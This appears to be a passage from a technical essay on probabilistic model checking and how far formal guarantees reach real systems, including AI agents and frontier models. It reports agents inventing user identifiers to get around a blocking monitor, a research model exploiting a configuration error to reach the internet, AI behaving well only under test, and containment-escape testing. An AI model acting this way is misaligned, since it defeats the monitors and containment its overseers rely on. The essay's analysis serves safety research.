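Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Thirteen used temporal logic, but only one, ProbGuard, had a probabilistic basis. When they repeated their search in September 2026, they found eleven more studies that met their criteria, including AgentGuard, which these counts leave out. ProbGuard and AgentGuard, both monitors, are the only examples they name of probabilistic model checking of agent plans. They rate the certainty of the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings as "very low" because it comes from one study in two narrow domains. They also describe those warnings as having PAC-style accuracy bounds, but the 30 runs per task were too few to support such bounds.

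The survey reports another result that affects what a probabilistic specification should say. In a study of agents handling customer transactions, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents made up user identifiers to try another. A bound on the probability of an unsafe action would miss this, because an agent that finishes nothing can satisfy it. The formula

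P≥0.9 [ ¬unsafe U done ]

requires the agent to finish the task with probability at least 0.9 and to do nothing unsafe before then. Both PRISM and Storm can check it, provided that somebody can supply a chain for the agent and a reliable label for "unsafe".

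## From a guarantee about a model to a claim about a deployed system

A Markov chain for an agent supports a claim about the deployed agent only if the two match in the ways that matter. Worn wheels, an overheating motor and a covered stop button have each broken that match in earlier examples. Six conditions cover these cases and most others:

| Condition | A failure at the doorway | How an engineer can look for it |
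|---|---|---|
| The states record everything that affects the next step | The motor overheats after twenty attempts | Test whether outcomes depend on earlier attempts |
| No transition is missing | A slow move can also end in a collision | Study the design and past accidents, and try to cause the event |
| The probabilities are right, or lie in the stated ranges | Worn wheels triple the risk of a fast move | Count outcomes and compute intervals |
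| The robot perceives its state accurately | The camera misses a glass door | Test the camera on labelled images |
| The labels mean what people mean | "Collision" leaves out a trapped finger | Ask the people whom the robot could hurt |
| The system stays the same | An update changes the policy | Monitor the robot and repeat the check after changes |

Some guarantees depend on only part of this list. A sure guarantee doesn't depend on the probabilities. A bound over every policy doesn't depend on perception, because a robot that misreads the doorway just picks a different action, which the bound also covers. Shields and checks of a frozen policy do depend on perception.

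An upper bound on harm also survives errors in the pessimistic direction. Suppose each real situation x corresponds to a model state f(x), and that two things are true:

- *Labels*: every situation that people would count as harmful corresponds to a state labelled "harm".
- *Transitions*: whatever has happened before, and whichever action the robot takes in x, the real probabilities of the next model state are among those the model permits for that action in f(x).

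Then the real risk is at most the model's maximum risk. To prove this, let Vₖ(s) be the model's highest probability of harm within k steps from state s. For k = 0, the bound follows from the label condition. Suppose the bound holds for k steps. The real risk within k + 1 steps is an average of the risks in the situations that may come next, and each of these risks is at most Vₖ of the corresponding state. The model permits the probabilities in this average by the transition condition, so the average is at most Vₖ₊₁.

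The proof takes a few lines, but an engineer may never be able to establish the transition condition for a real robot. The condition covers every situation the robot could meet, and no calculation inside the model provides evidence about whether it holds.

### One missing transition

In the doorway model, a slow move cannot end in a collision. Suppose a real slow move ends in a collision once in 10,000 tries. Then the claim that a slow robot surely avoids collisions is false. The robot collides at each doorway with probability 0.0001/0.1001, or about 0.1%, and has a 63% chance of colliding at least once over 1,000 doorways.

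None of the safeguards against computational error would reveal the problem. Exact arithmetic returns a risk of 0 for the slow robot, and a verified checker accepts the certificate. A shield that blocks "fast" permits every slow move. A test of 300 slow moves would show no collision 97% of the time. The engineer would need about 30,000 slow moves, or about 3,000 doorways, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

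If the real probability of any set of outcomes exceeds the model's by at most ε at every step, then the real risk over T steps is at most the model's risk plus Tε. The slow robot takes ten steps on average, and ten times 0.0001 is the 0.1% found above. To support a claim of "at most 0.001 within 1,000 steps" using this bound, the model has to be accurate to within a millionth at each step, even if its calculated risk is zero.

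Training can make an omission from a formal model more serious. Suppose a robot has 1,000 routes through a building, and the shortest one passes a staircase that the modeller forgot to include. A robot that picks routes at random passes the staircase on average once in 1,000 trips, but one trained to be quick passes it on every trip. Similarly, OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026 that a research model had exploited a configuration error that September to gain limited internet access. A formal model of a sealed computer would have omitted that route.

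### Aircraft that may change course

Large airliners carry a system, currently TCAS, that advises the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its successor, ACAS X, is unusually close to model checking because its designers modelled an encounter between aircraft as an MDP and computed the best advice for each state. RTCA, an American standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

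A guarantee for such a system depends on what the other aircraft may do. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, 25 seconds from meeting. One pilot receives advice to climb, takes 5 seconds to respond and then climbs at 25 feet a second (1,500 feet a minute). The two aircraft pass 500 feet apart if the other flies level, but they collide if it starts the same climb at the same moment. A model in which the other aircraft always holds its course has no path with this collision, so it could yield a sure guarantee that real traffic violates.

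*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) criticises earlier analyses of both systems for restrictions of this kind. It treats the other aircraft as an independent player that can change its speed and direction, and describes flight paths with differential equations. For each class of models, it gives conditions under which the pilot's own aircraft always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision.

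This removes a questionable assumption and needs no probabilities. However, it is a result about what some policy could achieve, like Pmin[F collision] = 0 at the doorway. An engineer would still have to show that ACAS X advises a safe manoeuvre and that the pilot follows the advice in time.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* uses reinforcement learning to search a simulator for likely failures, but the search gives no upper bound on the failures it missed. The paper also reports that ACAS X was safer than TCAS on several collections of simulated encounters and gave better alerts. Such a comparison can hold even when the absolute risk estimates are wrong. If real traffic contains twice as many dangerous encounters as the simulator, the risk doubles for both systems and their ranking stays the same. The ranking could change if the extra encounters were ones that ACAS X handles badly.

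### A camera on a taxiway

Perception can be the hardest part of a system to model. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle from a camera image, and a controller then steers. No tool can list all the images the camera might take.

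Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replaced the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities. They ran the network on 11,108 images with known answers. In 7,035 of these the aircraft was heading straight along the taxiway, and the network's readings were as follows:

| Reading | Images | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 0.675 |
| Left | 2,139 | 0.304 |
| Right | 148 | 0.021 |

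They made similar tables for the other headings and for five positions across the taxiway. Combined with a simple controller and simple rules for how the aircraft moves, the tables form a Markov chain that PRISM can check, whatever the size of the network. The aircraft fails if it moves more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

The published PRISM code makes the effect of the errors easy to calculate. An aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight, should keep going straight, but its first steering decision is wrong with probability 0.39. Most such mistakes are harmless because a later reading corrects them. The table shows what happens within ten decisions, with and without a guard that rejects suspicious images.

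| First failure within ten decisions | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Turns too far | 9.6% | 4.5% |

Without the guard, an aircraft fails in one way or the other with a probability of nearly one half after 29 decisions. No airline would accept these rates, but the analysis links a network's accuracy to an aircraft's safety, which a test of the network alone cannot do. The chain divides positions into only five bands, so a small measuring error near the edge of a band counts as a misreading.

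The guard uses rules that Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted from the network's internal values. If an image fails the check, the system takes another picture, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. In the model, each new picture passes or fails independently of the others, so the probability that ten in a row fail is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Păsăreanu and colleagues take the very small abort probability as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism works well.

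That figure assumes that faults in pictures taken moments apart are independent. If glare or a dirty lens spoils the first picture, it will probably spoil the next one too. In the extreme case where the cause always persists, the system aborts with probability 0.179. The same assumption affects the steering, because the chain draws a new perception error at every step, while a real shadow on the taxiway could cause errors in the network's output for several seconds.

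Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried to account for the limited number of images by computing confidence intervals with a tool called FACT. PRISM needed less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30, but FACT could not go beyond a horizon of 4 within two hours. To reach 4, they removed every transition they had not observed. For example, the network never classified a left heading as a right one in 2,101 images, although by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. In the one case they could compare, leaving out these transitions barely changed the interval and cut the running time from 141 seconds to 6.

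The intervals do not account for two assumptions, that the test images are a fair sample of what the camera will see and that the conditions will not change. Păsăreanu and colleagues state both assumptions and leave validating the models by hardware simulation to future work, so they do not compare their predictions with real taxiing.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes the assumption of unchanging conditions. It gives each scenario its own table of perception errors and its own time horizon, and checks the resulting model in PRISM, though the engineer still has to list the scenarios. Separate tables can matter when error rates differ between scenarios. Suppose a network misreads 1% of images in daylight and 20% at dusk, and a tenth of all runs take place at dusk. The pooled error rate of 2.9% implies a probability of about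 0.00002 for three misreadings in a row. The true average is 0.0008, over thirty times as high, because nearly all the triple errors happen at dusk.

### Failure rates too small to test

Regulators may require extremely low failure rates where a single failure could kill hundreds of people. A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, an engineer would need three billion hours without a failure to establish this rate with 95% confidence. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000, with no updates during that time.

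Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that the usual statistical methods all require an impractical amount of testing to establish the low failure rates that life-critical software needs. These include methods that extrapolate from the falling number of bugs found during development. Testing can still establish a moderate rate, such as one failure in 10,000 hours.

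Probabilistic model checking seems to help close the gap because it can combine moderate rates into a very small one, but the result can depend heavily on whether failures are independent. Suppose each of three sensors fails in a given hour with probability 10⁻⁴, a figure that 30,000 hours of testing can support. If the failures are independent, all three sensors fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻¹². But if one sensor failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three, such as ice, the probability is at least 10⁻⁶, a million times higher.

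An engineer trying to confirm by testing that shared failures occur less than once in a billion hours faces the original problem again. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to a remedy popular at the time, in which separate teams each write a version of a program and the system takes a majority vote. They argued that no feasible experiment could show that the versions fail independently at the required rates, and that independence was too doubtful to assume without evidence.

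A very small probability in a safety claim therefore has to come at least partly from knowledge of how the system works. For example, a robot arm may have a mechanical stop that prevents it from reaching a person. Nobody can yet explain as clearly why a large neural network will never produce a given output.

### Can anyone build a world model for advanced AI?

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI systems far more capable than one for taxiing an aircraft. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what the modeller is unsure about. A *specification* defines the acceptable outcomes. A *verifier* produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in the world model, ideally a proof that a separate program can check. In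 the doorway example, the world model is the MDP, the specification is the PCTL formula, and the verifier is a tool such as Storm with its certificates.

Worst-case guarantees appeal to people who worry about powerful AI systems, more because of opponents than because of chance failures. People or other AI systems may search for inputs that defeat an AI's safeguards, and they may be better at finding them than the testers are. An AI might also recognise a test and behave well only there. A bound that covers every input and every policy would hold in both cases.

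Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that nobody can build such a world model for the threats that matter most. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only through a model of that world. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never produce something dangerous would require a model that predicts what arbitrary molecules do in human bodies. Dickson also doubted that weaker guarantees would help. He argued that a bound of even 1% on the chance of a dangerous pathogen would be of little interest, and that a guarantee with 50% confidence would probably need a model almost as detailed as a near-certain guarantee would.

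Defenders of the approach reply that it does not require proving that the failure rate is zero, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. The verifier can also be weaker than a proof checker, for example a method that computes the bound with a known rate of convergence. This reply fairly corrects Dickson's description of the proposal, though it applies better to Dalrymple and colleagues than to Tegmark and Omohundro, who in 2023 argued for AI systems that provably cannot break their rules however intelligent they are. The reply does not answer the objection about the world model, because a probability computed from a wrong model is as unreliable as a proof from one.

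Suppose the screening program for the DNA machine misses 1% of dangerous orders. If the misses are independent, an attacker who submits 300 variants of a dangerous order has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A 1% bound on the probability that any dangerous order gets through in ten years, whatever the customers do, would be a far stronger guarantee. To obtain it, the modeller has to treat the customers as opponents and the verifier has to find the worst case. Dickson's dismissal of a 1% guarantee is therefore convincing when the 1% is a rate per order, but not for every 1% bound.

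A weak guarantee also doesn't need as accurate a model. By the Tε rule, a margin of 0.5 over 1,000 steps allows an error of 0.0005 at each step, 500 times what a margin of 0.001 allows. This helps a modeller who knows the mechanisms but is unsure of the numbers. Dickson's point still holds when the modeller has no idea how a molecule could cause disease, because allowing larger errors does not help in that case.

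A better reply is that a world model can be crude if its errors are pessimistic. How crude it can be depends on the claim:

| Claim about the DNA machine | What the model must cover |
|---|---|
| It makes only sequences on an approved list | The machine's software, hardware and chemistry |
| It never makes a known pathogen | The same, with a complete list of known pathogens |
| Its products never make anybody ill | Human bodies, ecosystems and the customers' actions |

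For the claim in the first row, experts judge the sequences on the list beforehand and the proof concerns the machine, so nobody has to predict an illness. However, researchers can't order sequences that aren't on the list. If the modeller drops the list and counts every unfamiliar sequence as dangerous, the maximum risk is 1 and the result is useless.

The same trade-off applies to a general-purpose AI. An engineer may be able to use a model of cables, computers and staff to bound the probability that an AI in a sealed laboratory sends a message outside. But people who want to use the AI will eventually act on its advice, and the model does not cover the effects of that advice, harmless or harmful. Both sides could accept this, but they disagree about how many valuable uses of AI would allow somebody to write and defend a model that covers the harm.

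### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple founded and directed the programme and is now its technical advisor. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, as programme director.

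The second part of the programme was originally meant to develop a general workflow in which advanced AI would help build safeguarded systems. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the agency would put its effort into a broader set of mathematical tools instead of funding specialised AI systems to use them. ARIA said it made this change because general AI models had advanced faster than expected. It cancelled the workflow project as part of the change.

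The revised plan in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* is to build an open-source toolkit that lets large groups of AI agents produce formally verified work quickly. The theoretical part of the plan is research on how to widen the range of systems that people can model, specify and certify. Cybersecurity is the main application, and funding for it remains open.

Several of the active projects continue work described earlier. Mirco Giacobbe leads one on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, and Alessandro Abate leads another on certifying AI agents. Radu Călinescu, who took part in the taxiing study, leads a project on a common framework for modelling and verifying systems that involve chance.

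ARIA says its conviction in the original vision is unchanged, so the new course doesn't concede that Dickson was right. The main test moves to computer systems, where engineers can inspect far more of what they have to model. The programme still aims to cover machines controlled by computers. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can write specifications and proofs at scale, but it would provide little evidence about models of biology or society.

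### When the code itself is the object

Proofs about software avoid much of the dispute because a program is already a precise mathematical object. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

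Anthropic and the company Theorem started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned the expected result of each test into a statement about every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data to a library. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The core of the proof checker Rocq verified Claude's proofs, and the work took a few weeks.

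These are sure guarantees, so nobody had to estimate a probability or decide which inputs were typical. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not come close to covering them.

The proofs still rely on a model, but it is much smaller than a model of the physical world. They assume a RISC-V processor, a description of how Linux behaves, a fixed memory budget and a single-threaded program. Compiling the same library for another processor produces different code, which needs its own proof. The model also doesn't cover faults in memory chips. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may also contain bugs that the proved statements don't cover.

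Engineers could use such proofs on the software that contains an AI system, such as the program that decides whether a network request may leave. This would rule out some transitions that the model omits. It would not have ruled out the configuration error of September 2026 unless the proof had covered the configuration as well as the code.

A neural network is also an exact object, since its weights are numbers in a file. An engineer can in principle prove that the program running it never reads the wrong part of memory, because the processor's specification defines what that means. But neither the weights nor the specification defines "helps a burglar", so a claim of that kind still requires a model of people and their purposes.

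### A bound as one premise

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A bound from PRISM or Storm can be one premise in this argument, and the rest of it has to support the six conditions.

Let A stand for "the model's assumptions hold". Then

Pr(harm) ≤ Pr(harm | A) + Pr(not A).

Suppose the tool gives a bound of 0.001 on the probability of harm, and the engineer is 95% confident in the model's assumptions. The total probability of harm is then at most 0.051, and nearly all of that bound comes from doubt about the model. A thousand times more computation might improve the tool's bound to 0.000001, but the total bound would still be above 0.05. The engineer would do better to test the assumptions, or to prevent a failed assumption from leading directly to harm. If a soft bumper prevents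 injury in nine out of ten cases where the model is wrong, the total bound falls to about 0.006.

The 95% is the engineer's judgement, since nobody can count how often models like this one turn out to be wrong. Writing it as a separate premise at least lets a reviewer who disagrees challenge it without redoing the calculation.

A model check can also turn a claim that is hard to test into one that is easier to test. Suppose the claim is that a slow robot has at most a 5% chance of a collision over 1,000 doorways. That allows a risk of about 0.00005 per doorway or, if each doorway takes ten slow moves on average, about 0.000005 per move. By the rule of three, the engineer needs some 600,000 slow moves without a collision to support the per-move figure. Several robots could make these moves in a test hall, on every type of floor and door in the hospital. The safety case would then rest on the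 test results, the calculation that connects them to the claim, and the argument that the hall resembles the hospital.

AI developers have begun to use the term "safety case". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any further large reinforcement-learning run of the company's most advanced models. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour appears as models become more capable.

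Some of OpenAI's safeguards have figures that could go into a probabilistic model. In EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company describes a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. An engineer could combine this delay with the time a harmful action takes and compute the chance that the halt comes too late. The calculation also needs the probability that somebody gives the instruction in time, which depends on whether the monitors detect what the model is doing.

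OpenAI gathers some evidence on containment by having teams of its models try to escape or reach the internet. If 300 attempts all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the chance that a similar attempt succeeds. That limit does not apply to a more capable model, which may try something the tested models did not.
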